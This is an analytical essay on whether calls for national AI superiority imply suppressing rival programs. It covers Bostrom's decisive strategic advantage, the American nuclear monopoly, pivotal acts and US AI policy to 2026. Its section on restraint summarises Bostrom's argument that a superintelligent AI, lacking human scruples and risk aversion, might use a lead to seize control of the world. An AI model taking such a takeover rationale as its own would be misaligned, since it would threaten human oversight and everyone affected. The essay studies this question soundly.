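# Calls for decisive national AI superiority, and whether they imply suppressing rival programs

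## The question and its terms

Since 2023, officials, strategists and heads of AI companies, most of them American, have said that their country must win a race in artificial intelligence, usually against China, but they do not all mean the same thing by winning. The day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the AI data company Scale AI, ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post that read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War." Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts both the advertisement and Wang's earlier testimony to a House Armed Services subcommittee that victory goes to the country that puts new technology into war-fighting fastest and most effectively. By that definition, America could win without closing or slowing any Chinese laboratory.

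Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had used nearly the same words about seven months earlier. His essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) called AI a matter of national security in which "the United States must win". He argued that America should get ahead and then use its position "to enforce safety norms on the rest of the world", as it did with nuclear weapons. Under such a regime, a Chinese laboratory could not operate as it pleased. The word "win" alone therefore doesn't establish whether a writer is also calling for rival programs to be stopped.

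Most of these statements concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. This year's frontier model will be ordinary in a year or two, so any limit on frontier AI needs a threshold that is either fixed or regularly updated. Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI. It is the obvious thing for a government to control because it is physical, expensive and countable. But Aschenbrenner estimates that better algorithms account for at least half of AI progress, and says an engineer could explain the essential recipe in an hour-long phone call. Superintelligence is hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. A lead is the time, counted in months, that a rival would need to reach the leader's present capability.

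### From advantage to control

Much of the debate borrows two terms from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. One is "decisive strategic advantage", which his 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines as a "level of technological and other advantages sufficient to enable complete world domination". *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) quotes this definition and tightens it, requiring the leader to have an effective answer to every possible move by its opponents. Most talk of AI dominance refers to something well short of this.

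*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which Wang later wrote with Dan Hendrycks and Eric Schmidt, distinguishes "subnuclear dominance" from a "strategic monopoly". A state with subnuclear dominance could subdue its adversaries, say with a cyberweapon that wrecks their infrastructure, while their nuclear deterrent still worked. A state with a strategic monopoly would also have overturned the nuclear balance and could decide its rivals' fate. Only the monopoly comes close to what Bostrom had in mind. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) similarly holds that superintelligence would have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation to provide what it calls a decisive military advantage. This condition matters here because a state that can still retaliate can refuse to close its laboratories.

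In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines his other term, "singleton", as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a friendly superintelligent machine would all qualify. A singleton could contain a great variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal state does.

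A state could hold a decisive strategic advantage without using it to form a singleton. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, her notes for a reading group on the book, asks separately whether a project will gain the advantage and whether it will use it to form a singleton. Several often-cited sentences concern only ability. Bostrom wrote in 2005 that an agency with a decisive lead "could use its technological superiority to prevent other agencies from catching up". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) says that the first to build superintelligence could forcibly stop all other AI programs, by threat or military action. Neither sentence reports anyone's plan. Whether to use the lead this way is a choice, and *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) recounts Bostrom's view that some of the things that would dissuade a human organisation from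 seizing control would have less influence on a machine. Evidence about the choice has to come from what people say they would do with a lead and from what states have already done with the leads they have.

Forming a singleton and holding back a rival's AI are different acts, however. Bostrom allows for a singleton that nobody imposes, for instance if all advanced cultures come to accept the same values, or if a moral code spreads because each newcomer benefits from following it. And a state far from having a decisive strategic advantage can already hold back a rival's AI by refusing to sell that rival chips.

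### Five things a leader can do to a rival

Suppression is any action a state takes to slow, cap or halt a rival's AI development, as distinct from outperforming that rival. A state that leads in AI has roughly five options.

1. It can outcompete the rival. It trains better models, builds more datacentres and power plants, wins more customers, and leaves the rival's laboratories alone.
2. It can deny inputs, by withholding chips, the tools that make chips, or access to its own models. Access matters because of distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, which can copy part of its ability cheaply.
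3. It can negotiate limits. The rival agrees to a cap or a halt, normally in return for something, and could have said no at a tolerable price.
4. It can coerce limits. The rival accepts because the leader threatens something worse. Enforced non-proliferation usually belongs here: the leading state or coalition sets limits on who may develop certain AI and upholds them with its own power.
5. It can turn to sabotage or force, and wreck the rival's datacentres with malware, agents or missiles. Strategists speak of a preventive attack when a state uses force now to stop another from becoming stronger later.

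Of these, only outcompeting is not a form of suppression. They are ordered by how far the leader intervenes in the rival's own program, and this order has little to do with how much each one slows that program. A treaty that both sides keep could stop more research than a dozen air strikes, and denial may achieve very little against a country that learns to make its own chips.

A single text can span the whole scale. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to build its great compute clusters at home and keep ahead (outcompeting), and he calls the American chip controls prescient (denial). He hopes to offer China a deal once it knows it has lost, modelled on the nuclear regime, which American military power underwrites. In a footnote, he says that while everyone is racing there will be "a big incentive to try to disable the enemy superintelligence clusters". He is forecasting the incentives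 of all the racers rather than advising Washington, and in the body of the essay he worries about sabotage of Western projects. Judging the essay by that footnote alone, or by the passages on building clusters alone, would misrepresent his position.

Classifying a proposal depends on three distinctions besides the action it calls for. The first is whether slowing the rival is the aim or a side effect. A rough test is whether the measure's proponents would call it a failure if it did everything else they promised but the rival's AI kept its pace. The second is whether the limit is partial or total, since delaying a competitor by a year is a different policy from shutting it out for good. The third is whether the limit covers all AI or only frontier AI. Aschenbrenner's deal, for example, would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with the states that accept it. Under the deal, China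 would give up building the most powerful systems but could still use a good deal of AI, much as the nuclear regime he cites offered help with peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for non-proliferation.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a government bans the sale of advanced chips to a rival and gives military use as its reason. The same chip can train a targeting system or a chatbot, and the seller cannot tell which it will be used for, so the ban slows every laboratory in the rival country. This is certainly denial, but whether it is also suppression depends on the aim. If the ministers behind the ban would be content to see the rival's civilian laboratories advance rapidly using domestically made chips, the general slowdown is a side effect they foresaw and accepted. If that prospect would alarm them just as much, they want suppression, and military use is their reason for wanting it. The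 stated purpose is evidence of the aim but does not settle it. Transformer, for example, describes the American chip controls as part of a containment strategy that came to centre on slowing China's progress.

A treaty signed under pressure is harder to classify, because it could result from either negotiation or coercion. The leader has coerced a state if refusing would bring a penalty that the leader would not otherwise have imposed, and has negotiated if refusing would merely leave that state behind. Aschenbrenner's proposed deal is a borderline case. Its timing resembles hard bargaining, since the United States makes the offer once China can see that it will not win and that its "only option is to come to the table". But the deal also offers China a guarantee of "noninterference in their affairs", which is worth having only if interference is otherwise a real prospect. Together with the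 appeal to a non-proliferation regime that rests on American arms, this guarantee puts the deal nearer to coercion, although Aschenbrenner never spells out a threat. The deal counts as suppression either way, because its purpose is to limit what China may build.

A company, or a country's companies together, might sell such good AI so cheaply that foreign laboratories lose their customers and cannot pay for their next training run. The rival country's frontier development would slow, perhaps to a stop, even as it used more AI. This is still outcompeting as long as the sellers' aim is to make sales. It becomes suppression when they do something that makes sense only as a way of stopping the other side, such as buying chips they don't intend to use. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that a national project could offer AI systems as drop-in replacements for human workers, gain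 a large economic advantage, and potentially convert that advantage into "stable control". Converting it would take a further decision, and a seller's market share doesn't prove that the seller has made that decision.

The hardest of the four is a halt that binds the leader too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has argued for some twenty years that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, proposed one in *TIME* on 29 March 2023. He had declined to sign a recent open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, because he thought it asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He might have exempted systems trained solely on biology, but would drop even that if it complicated matters. States would shut down the large clusters, track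 every AI chip sold, and cap the compute anyone may use to train a system, lowering the cap over the years as algorithms grew more efficient. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the members should be willing to destroy it by air strike, even at some risk of nuclear exchange.

On the scale, this plan runs from negotiation among the members to force against holdouts. In notes added over the next two days, Yudkowsky denied that he had called for nuclear strikes; he meant the risk that the other side might retaliate. He granted that treaties normally bind only their signatories and that an alliance which struck a non-signatory would be doing something extraordinary, and he cited Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent. He did not expect anyone to adopt the plan. In a later essay, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he restates it with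 the specialised chips gathered into a limited number of datacentres under international supervision. He imagines the United States and China together warning North Korea to close a secret datacentre, and argues that such force should be predictable enough for every state to avoid it.

The moratorium meets the definition of suppression, because its members would act in order to halt other states' AI development. Yudkowsky is blunter about the means than almost anyone who wants to win. Yet he also wrote that China must see that the United States "is not seeking an advantage", and his moratorium would close American laboratories too. A state can therefore try to halt its rivals' programs without seeking AI superiority. The enforcers would need military superiority in the older sense over any holdout, and a freeze might suit whoever was ahead when it began, but neither point makes AI superiority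 the goal. The proposal does not show whether a state could seek superiority and leave its rivals' programs alone, which is the harder question and the one that the calls to win raise.

### Four verdicts on a text

Under these definitions, each speech, essay or strategy falls into one of four categories. A text states suppression as an aim if its author explicitly says that the leader should slow, cap or halt a rival's AI. Aschenbrenner's sentence about enforcing safety norms on the rest of the world and Yudkowsky's sentence about the air strike both qualify.

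A text entails suppression when its author never mentions suppression but could not achieve the stated goal without it. To check, one can try to imagine the goal fully met while the rival's laboratories work as hard as they like. For example, someone who demands that no dictatorship ever possess superintelligence, without saying how to prevent it, implicitly asks for suppression unless he believes dictatorships could not build it anyway. Entailment nearly always depends on a background belief like this, and a reader who claims it should state which one.

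A text leaves suppression open when its goal could be met whether or not the leader holds its rival back. Wang's advertisement is one example. Another is the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's claim, which Transformer quotes from an essay he wrote against AI safety regulation, that the greatest risk of AI is that China wins "global dominance" and the West does not. The West could avert that by building faster or by stopping China from building, and the quoted claim is consistent with either. A text rules suppression out only if its author says that the leader would let the rival's laboratories carry on even when it could stop them, so a friendly tone or silence on the subject is not enough.

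The open cases should stay separate from the neighbouring groups, because talk of an AI war does not show that the speaker intends to stop the enemy's laboratories. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* makes a similar inference, with some care, when it supposes that a nation racing to superintelligence "likely envisions some end state", perhaps an advantage large enough to take over the world. This may well be what racers want, but it is inferred from the fact that they are racing, and recording it as their own aim would assume what needs to be shown. Many people who use the slogan may have no end state in mind. Some of them, Transformer notes, want government contracts or looser regulation, and Wang's company had won a $249 million deal with the Defense Department in 2022.

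Counting the open cases as "rules out" is just as damaging, because it credits people with restraint they never promised. A speaker may say nothing about the rival because he has not thought that far, or because it would be undiplomatic. Misreading silence would also distort the comparison with Bostrom, who gave reasons to think that human winners might hold back. Every vague slogan since 2023 would count as evidence for him if silence meant restraint, or against him if it meant a threat, even though nobody had said what they would do.

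## The older expectation that human winners might hold back

Bostrom ends the fifth chapter of *Superintelligence*, *Decisive Strategic Advantage*, with about three pages on why human winners might hold back. He asks whether a project with such an advantage would choose to use it to form a singleton. He has already argued that a project could gain this advantage even with a rival close behind. Suppose an AI needs a year to go from roughly human ability to strong superintelligence, and takes nine months to reach what he calls the crossover, after which its own work drives most of its further improvement. A project six months ahead completes the year in month 12, while its rival reaches the crossover only in month 15. The leader then has an opportunity to disable the rival project and make its own control permanent. Whether people would take that opportunity depends on their motives, and Bostrom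 looks to history for evidence about them.

### The American nuclear monopoly

Bostrom's example, which he calls only "vaguely analogous", is the United States between its first atomic bomb in 1945 and the first Soviet one in 1949. He thinks that in those years, and for some time afterwards, America may have had a decisive military advantage or been in a position to get one. He describes two ways America could have used it to form a singleton. It could have put all its strength into building up its arsenal, then threatened a nuclear first strike on the industry behind any budding nuclear program, in the Soviet Union or anywhere else, and carried out the threat if it failed. Or it could have used the arsenal as a bargaining chip to obtain a United Nations without vetoes, which alone would hold nuclear weapons and would do whatever was necessary to keep any country from making its own. Bostrom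 calls the bargain more benign, and it is, but it too would have ended the Soviet bomb program, so both courses count as suppression.

On 14 June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American version of the bargain to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, telling the delegates that they had come to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). An international agency would take over uranium and thorium mining and nuclear technology, and the United States would give up its monopoly. The permanent members of the Security Council would give up their vetoes on nuclear matters, so that none of them could block its own punishment. The plan was sterner than the American study that preceded it, the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which according to Los Alamos National Laboratory relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment.

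Stalin rejected the Baruch Plan because he saw that the other members could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies. Moscow also had reason to dislike the order of events. According to *LessWrong*'s *you need to know about the baruch plan* (2026), the Soviets would have had to admit intrusive inspectors in return for a promise that America would disarm eventually. Negotiations continued until the Soviet test of 1949, and the commission ended in 1952.

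It is debatable how much America was really offering in the Baruch Plan. The foreword to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan*, written in the run-up to the SALT II arms talks, describes the plan as an early and serious attempt at international control. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) are warier in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, which reviews the years 1944 to 1951. They found that radical schemes of control can win broad support when a technology threatens humanity's existence, but that this support can be tenuous and cynical. A government risks little by offering to give up its monopoly on terms it expects its rival to refuse. Even a sincere offer might have failed. Bostrom recounts that when Ronald Reagan offered in 1986 to share missile-defence technology with the Soviet Union, Mikhail Gorbachev took the offer for a ruse, since the Americans would not even share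 their technology for milking cows.

So the United States neither attacked the Soviet Union nor got its bargain, and an arms race followed. Although it declined to use force, it had practiced denial by hiding the Manhattan Project from the Soviets even while the two countries were allies against Germany.

America may also have lacked the means to win. In the discussion under Grace's reading notes, one reader noted that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing a huge part of its territory, army and industry to the Germans in 1941–42. He doubted that losing a few cities would have crippled it, and guessed that Stalin would have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. Another reader answered that this supports Bostrom's argument, because a government facing even odds of hegemony and destruction would probably decline the gamble. Both may be right, but if America could not have won, its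 conduct is poor evidence of how a country that could win would behave.

### Five things that might dissuade a human winner

Bostrom lists considerations that might dissuade a human organisation from creating a singleton, and asks whether each would restrain a superintelligent AI in the same position. He never says which considerations held America back.

- People and governments mostly value each further unit of a resource less than the one before. Few people would stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, and a state will not normally risk all its territory for a ten percent chance of a tenfold expansion. Both bets break even on average, so someone to whom twice as much was worth exactly twice as much would have nothing against them. An AI might value resources in that way, and might then accept a risky bid for the whole world.
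- Many people don't maximise anything. They settle for good enough, they dislike risk for its own sake, they obey rules that forbid certain acts whatever the benefit, or they act out a role they believe they hold. An artificial agent need not have any of these habits.
- Winners can't be sure what would follow. Revolutions often succeed and still fail to bring what their leaders promised, and people hesitate before an act that breaks norms, has no precedent and allows no return. A superintelligence might see the outcome more clearly.
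- Conspirators have to fear one another. If sixty members of a group of a hundred can disenfranchise the other forty, then thirty-five of the sixty can do the same to the remaining twenty-five, and twenty of those thirty-five to the last fifteen. Every one of the original hundred therefore has a reason to uphold the rules that prevent the first step. A single unified AI has no factions.
- Takeover costs a great deal in lives, money, politics and conscience. Bostrom thinks the costs of world conquest by nuclear war would have been almost unthinkably large even during the monopoly, whereas a negotiated agreement might have cost relatively little.

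Unlike the other four factors, costs depend more on the technology than on who holds it. Bostrom imagines a nation so far ahead that it could disarm every other country at the press of a button, with nobody hurt and hardly anything damaged, which would make a first strike far more tempting. He goes further and imagines a leading nation using extremely effective propaganda to persuade foreign populations to disarm. If the aim was to benefit everybody, say by setting up a fair and representative world government, he is not sure there would be a convincing moral objection.

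### How strong the claim is

Bostrom describes a comparative tendency. He lists considerations that "might dissuade" a human organisation, but he gives no probability and does not predict that a human winner would hold back. He concludes that these considerations "point to an increased likelihood" that a future power with superintelligence and a large enough advantage would use it to form a singleton. In *Dialogue Review*'s *Superintelligent takeover*, Ben Walker paraphrases the chapter more strongly, writing that "quintessentially human considerations" prevented America from exploiting its monopoly. The book does not make that causal claim about the 1940s.

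The phrase "a future power with superintelligence" could describe a government that owns a superintelligence as well as an AI acting on its own, and the first case is the one that concerns today's statesmen. They would still have human desires and scruples, but their machine could reduce their uncertainty about the outcome and make takeover easier. Bostrom allows in a note that fear of factions would persist unless the group had found new ways to bind its members to an agreement. His argument therefore implies that the restraint of 1945–49 should weaken as the leading power's technology improves, even if people remain in charge.

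Bostrom's claim is also about singletons, which leaves a good deal of room for suppression. Earlier in the chapter he writes that a powerful state might try to acquire foreign AI projects by espionage, theft, kidnapping, bribery, threats or conquest. It might destroy a project it could not acquire, especially if the host country had no effective deterrent. A leading state could therefore slow its rival's AI without contradicting anything Bostrom says about restraint.

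### People who wanted to use the monopoly

Bostrom names Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, as prominent intellectuals who advocated launching or threatening a first strike. Russell, a philosopher with a long record of opposing wars, said different things in different years. In *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, Ray Perkins (1994) sorts his statements using a distinction that is also useful in other cases. An unconditional advocate of preventive war holds that the West should attack now or soon, while a conditional advocate holds that it should attack unless the Soviets, under threat of war, agree to international controls. A conditional advocate may expect the Soviets to give in, but if he expects them to refuse, he is recommending a policy that he believes will lead to war.

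| Date | Occasion | Russell's position | Did he expect Moscow to yield? |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1945 | Private letter | Only an American war on Russia and a world empire could save the world, but he "should not dream of advocating" it | Not discussed |
| October 1945 | Article in *Cavalcade* | A confederation of states; war is justified if Russia refuses to join after time to consider | No estimate |
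| December 1947 | Speech to the Royal Empire Society | Russia must join the alliance or face war | He was inclined to think so |
| March 1948 | Article in *The New Leader* | The same threat | "No opinion" |
| May 1948 | Private letter to Walter Marseille | The same threat; communism must be "wiped out" | No |
| November 1948 | Talk at Westminster School | Strengthen the West; asked about another war, he preferred one before Russia had the bomb to one after, or to submission | He hoped that strength would deter it |
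| September 1949 | Article in *The New Leader* | Insist on controls while the advantage lasts, to the point of war if necessary | Yes, if the West was plainly stronger |

Perkins concludes that Russell never advocated war unconditionally, and that only the letter to Marseille recommends a threat he expected to fail. David Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* (2002), prefers to call the policy a conditional threat meant to prevent war. Perkins replied that they agree on what Russell proposed and that he does not much mind what anyone calls it. Some contemporaries gave the distinction less weight. Andrew Bone records that in November 1950 the Cambridge University Labour Club voted 28 to 8 to condemn Russell's recent statements "on the desirability of a preventive war". The condition softens the policy only to a degree because, as Russell himself told the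 BBC in 1959, nobody can threaten without being prepared to have his bluff called.

Albert Einstein, who shared Russell's hope for a world government, proposed a gentler way to reach it. He wanted to invite the Russians to join, go ahead without them if they refused, and keep working toward their eventual membership.

Von Neumann's view was harsher, but the evidence for it is thinner and rests largely on one remark: "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" According to American Heritage's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a notice of William Poundstone's book, *Life* magazine quoted the remark in 1950, while Bostrom cites a 1957 piece by Blair. The notice also counts Russell among those who made von Neumann's argument, and then discusses his letter of September 1945, in which he refused to advocate the war he described. Bostrom allows that von Neumann may have been burnishing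 his anti-communist credentials, and that nobody can now establish whether he would have launched a strike if the decision had been his. The Soviet Union already had the bomb by 1950, so the remark is a poor guide to what he would have done with a monopoly, although it leaves little doubt that he opposed waiting.

Some of the people who thought this way were military officers. In 1950 Major General Orville Anderson, commandant of the Air War College, told a reporter that, given the order, he could break up Russia's "five A-bomb nests in a week" (reprinted in History News Network's *Quote of the Day*, 2006). Perkins mentions secret Pentagon plans of 1946–50, with names such as Broiler and Trojan, for surprise nuclear attacks on the Soviet Union. The plans alone do not show an intention to attack, because military staffs plan for many things their governments never do. But the military historian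 Gian Gentile finds that the idea of preventive war became widespread after 1945 and influenced planning. He writes that leaders who favoured striking first were often cryptic about it because it went against a powerful American ideal. Public speeches therefore understated the support for it in Washington.

Bostrom knew about Russell and von Neumann, but he was asking what organisations do, and the American government did not attack, so none of this refutes him. Still, the restraint was contested. Some clever people thought it a mistake because they expected a far worse war once both sides had bombs.

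### When waiting looks dangerous

Before *Superintelligence* came out, Carl Shulman and Stuart Armstrong had argued that the nuclear record offers relatively little evidence about whether leaders would forsake or delay a decisive military advantage to avoid risking a global catastrophe. Manhattan Project scientists considered whether a test might start a self-sustaining reaction in the atmosphere and kill everyone. Informal calculations suggested that this was extremely improbable, and a more formal analysis came only after the tests. Leaders therefore never had to choose between a decisive weapon and a serious chance of destroying the world.

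This is a different kind of restraint from the one Bostrom discusses. A government can refrain from building the weapon, or it can build the weapon and refrain from using it on its rivals. With AI the two may conflict, because a leader who fears a catastrophe has a reason to slow its own project and also a reason to stop everyone else's. Shulman and Armstrong thought that if early AI systems gave some powers a decisive advantage without causing a disaster, those powers might use them to enforce safety rules and so get a chance to "go slow" on the next steps. They also thought enforcement would be easier than in 1945–49. A rival a few months behind could be many technological generations behind, and a leader could secure its monopoly with far less loss of life than America would have caused in securing its own.

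Yudkowsky calls such a step a "pivotal act". A project that has built a safe, very capable AI uses it to perform one large act that stops others from building a dangerous one. The reasoning is that a careful team's success protects nobody if a careless team succeeds soon afterwards. The act can fall well short of creating a singleton, but it is still suppression. Bostrom's list gives reasons against acting but omits the consideration that this argument depends on, the harm that could come from doing nothing. Someone who believes that inaction means extinction can be averse to risk, loyal to rules and horrified by coercion, and still conclude that the leader must stop its rivals. Russell had made much the same argument about the bomb.

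In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch objected to plans for a team with safe AI to shut down all other AI projects forcibly, even if nonviolently. He knew a number of people who argued, some joking and some serious, that this was the best or only way to reduce the risk, and he found their arguments flawed. He also thought that such a plan harms any institution that adopts it, because it makes others hostile long before anyone can carry it out. A laboratory that expects a competitor to shut it down has good reason to hurry, hide its work or seek its government's protection. Critch added that successful AI laboratories did not seem to hold this philosophy. In a sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he proposed that many people and institutions should bring about the change together, through many acts. That takes more coordination, but he thought it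 might be more practical and involve less extreme risks.

His objection also applies to states. If announcing a plan to halt foreign laboratories would make foreigners race, a prudent government would not mention such a plan even if it had one, so anyone studying its speeches could not tell from its silence whether it did.

### What the expectation predicts

Bostrom's argument is about people who already hold a decisive strategic advantage, and no statesman does. Present statements and policies can still be evidence for or against it, because the considerations he lists should already influence people seeking a lead. If those considerations do influence them, four things should be true of statesmen today.

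1. Most of them should describe a victory that their rivals' laboratories could survive. It would count against the expectation if heads of government or official strategies said that the leader should shut rivals out of frontier AI for good. Silence would count neither way, given how cryptic the officials of the 1940s were.
2. Those who do want to slow a rival should prefer measures that cost their own side little and that they can reverse, such as withholding exports, to threats and force. A government that threatened or sabotaged the laboratories of a nuclear-armed rival would be behaving as the expectation says it should not.
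3. When they explain why they go no further, they should give reasons like Bostrom's: the danger of war, a rule they will not break, doubt about what would follow, opposition at home. If the only reason they give is that it would not work, their restraint would disappear once it could.
4. Willingness to impose limits should rise as the expected cost falls. People who think AI could disarm a rival bloodlessly should speak of doing so more readily than people who regard it as one more industry. Fear of a catastrophe should have a similar effect, though Bostrom's list does not include it. The best evidence for restraint would come from a leader who expected overwhelming and nearly costless superiority and still promised, at some price to himself, to let foreign laboratories carry on.

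## Superiority as leadership in technology and markets

If today's leaders are as wary of domination as Bostrom's list suggests they should be, their official documents should describe a victory that lets Chinese laboratories keep operating. Between October 2024 and October 2026, two American presidents issued memoranda, orders and plans on AI. Most of these describe winning as America holding the lead in model quality, computing power or number of customers. They contain much less about what should happen to other countries' laboratories.

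### From leading the world to unchallenged dominance

The oldest of them is the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which Joe Biden issued on 24 October 2024. Its first objective is that the United States "must lead the world's development of safe, secure, and trustworthy AI". Biden warned that competitors were working hard to catch up and might soon commit resources that American developers could not match without government support. Most of the support he ordered was domestic. He told agencies to bring in foreign AI specialists, to streamline permits for datacentres and power lines, and to plan their own computing facilities with large AI models in mind. He wrote that success would depend on "the preeminence of United States technology and innovation" and on American leadership in developing international norms.

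Biden also wanted to protect American secrets. He asked the committee that screens foreign investment to consider whether a deal would give foreigners access to training techniques, and he justified such protection as a way "to maintain a lead in foundational capabilities". Withholding know-how is a mild form of denial. A country can extend its lead either by speeding up or by slowing its rivals down. Biden's memorandum is overwhelmingly about speeding up, so it leaves open whether the United States should suppress rival programs. His administration had gone further than the memorandum two years earlier, when it restricted chip sales to China. The memorandum also has a classified annex on countering adversaries' use of AI, which outsiders cannot assess.

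On 23 January 2025, three days after returning to office, Trump signed Executive Order 14179. Its aim, according to Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* (2025), was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" in order to promote human flourishing, competitiveness and national security. The R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* also quotes the order's phrase "solidify our position as the global leader in AI". To write "sustain", the drafters must have thought America was already dominant, even though the Chinese company DeepSeek had released its R1 model on the day Trump took office. Dominance in this sense was evidently compatible with active Chinese laboratories. The order still leaves suppression open, because Trump did not promise to let those laboratories continue if he could stop them.

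Six months later the wording was stronger. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), subtitled *Winning the Race*, opens with a statement by Trump that America must "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Trump now described dominance as something still to be achieved, and "unchallenged", read literally, means that no challenger remains.

A country's dominance can go unchallenged because it outperforms its rivals or because it stops them from competing. Trump's next sentence, about harnessing "the full power of American innovation", suggests the first. So does the plan's introduction, partly reprinted in *Noteworthy* (2025), an annotated edition from the think tank CNAS. It says America must win the AI race as it won the space race. The United States won the space race by landing on the Moon, and the Soviet Union kept launching rockets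 afterward.

The phrase implies suppressing China's program only if one believes that China will stay close behind however fast America builds. Some people believe roughly that. A 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security outlet, puts the gap between American and Chinese frontier models at two to three months, down from more than a year, despite the export controls. Anyone who accepts this figure and doubts that America can pull away again would have to conclude that America can achieve unchallenged dominance only by holding China back.

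The plan therefore leaves open whether winning requires suppressing rivals, but it does recommend denying them some technology through stricter enforcement of chip export controls. The Cipher Brief's contributor, a critic, describes the plan as capturing a strategy of "maximum acceleration and denial of Beijing's access to semiconductor chips and technology". This summary gives denial more prominence than the plan's own definition of winning does.

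In the introduction, this definition is about size: whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards and reap broad economic ...". The government's web page for the plan, *AI Action Plan*, has "security benefits" instead of "military benefits". The page also lists "Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack", an order Trump signed on 23 July 2025. A stack is everything needed to run AI, from chips and servers through data and models to finished applications. The order set up a program to help American companies sell such packages abroad, so that other countries would depend less on AI from America's adversaries. It uses government help to outcompete rivals for foreign customers and does not address what happens to the rivals' research.

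Later orders use similar language. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a program for AI in science, with an order that places America "in a race for global technology dominance" (text reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Launching the Genesis Mission*). The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order of 2 June, links "our global AI dominance" to better cybersecurity. It invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before other trusted partners receive them, and it expressly rules out compulsory licensing. It mentions adversaries' designs on American AI in connection with theft of intellectual property. Neither order calls for suppressing rival programs or rules it out.

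A second document from June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), replaced Biden's memorandum and promises "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". This phrase sounds more like Bostrom than any other in the series, but the memorandum does not define "decisive", and most of its provisions are about procurement. Soldiers and intelligence officers are to get the newest models quickly and from several vendors, and no company may keep the power to switch those models off. Two provisions concern foreign rivals. The government will help companies guard against distillation, and the State Department will work with allies to "address" threats from foreign AI, which could mean anything from a warning to an embargo. The memorandum therefore leaves suppression open too, and a classified annex is again to follow.

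The White House fact sheet on this memorandum, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), is a fair guide to what the administration wanted "dominance" to bring to mind. Under the heading "Driving American AI dominance", it lists the Action Plan, an order against ideological bias in the AI that the government uses, a proposed legislative framework, agreements with eight AI companies to work on classified military networks, an order on cybersecurity, and private investment in America. None of these is chiefly an action against a foreign laboratory. However, fact sheets are written to promote a policy, and this one omits the chip controls.

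### "Super Intelligence" as an official name for AI

On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered the executive branch to stop using the term "artificial intelligence" and to write "Super Intelligence" instead. The order, printed in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, applies the new name to the technologies that federal law already defined as artificial intelligence. In official American usage, the term therefore no longer refers specifically to hypothetical superintelligence, and an official who speaks of leading in Super Intelligence may be talking about a chatbot or a program that reads X-rays.

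On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on Truth Social, his social network. Its task, as quoted in Gulf News' *Trump unveils 'Super Intelligence Force' as US races ahead in AI*, is to "ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". Under the definition Trump had adopted five days earlier, this goes little further than Biden's 2024 goal of leading the world in AI, though a reader who knows Bostrom might take it as a bid for the kind of machine that could confer a decisive strategic advantage.

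The Force's reported duties are administrative. According to the Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, it has 120 days to report on the risks of AI to finance, energy, transport, water and other services, and on whether laboratories should have to notify the government of security breaches. Its chairman, the Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". LBC's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force' to oversee AI policy* (2026) reports this remark alongside Trump's statement that he did not want to work with Xi Jinping on governing AI. Refusing to work with Xi rules out limiting China's AI program by agreement, but neither that refusal nor the wish to be first implies a plan to limit it by harsher means. The announcement leaves open whether the United States would try to suppress rival programs.

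### Counting customers

Official documents seldom explain how to tell whether America has won. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who was Trump's first AI czar and whom the Force's reported charter lists as an outside participant, has offered a test that other supporters of AI exports also use. By his test, America will have won if most of the world's AI runs on American chips and models some years from now, and lost if most of it runs on Chinese ones. The Action Plan's sentence about the largest ecosystem expresses nearly the same idea.

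The reasoning comes from the computer industry. Programmers write for the chips that most people already own, and their programs make those chips more useful, which attracts more buyers. A company that gets ahead in such a market can stay ahead for a long time, and its conventions become industry standards. A lead in model quality may last only a few months, but a country that has built its datacentres around one company's hardware will find it expensive to switch.

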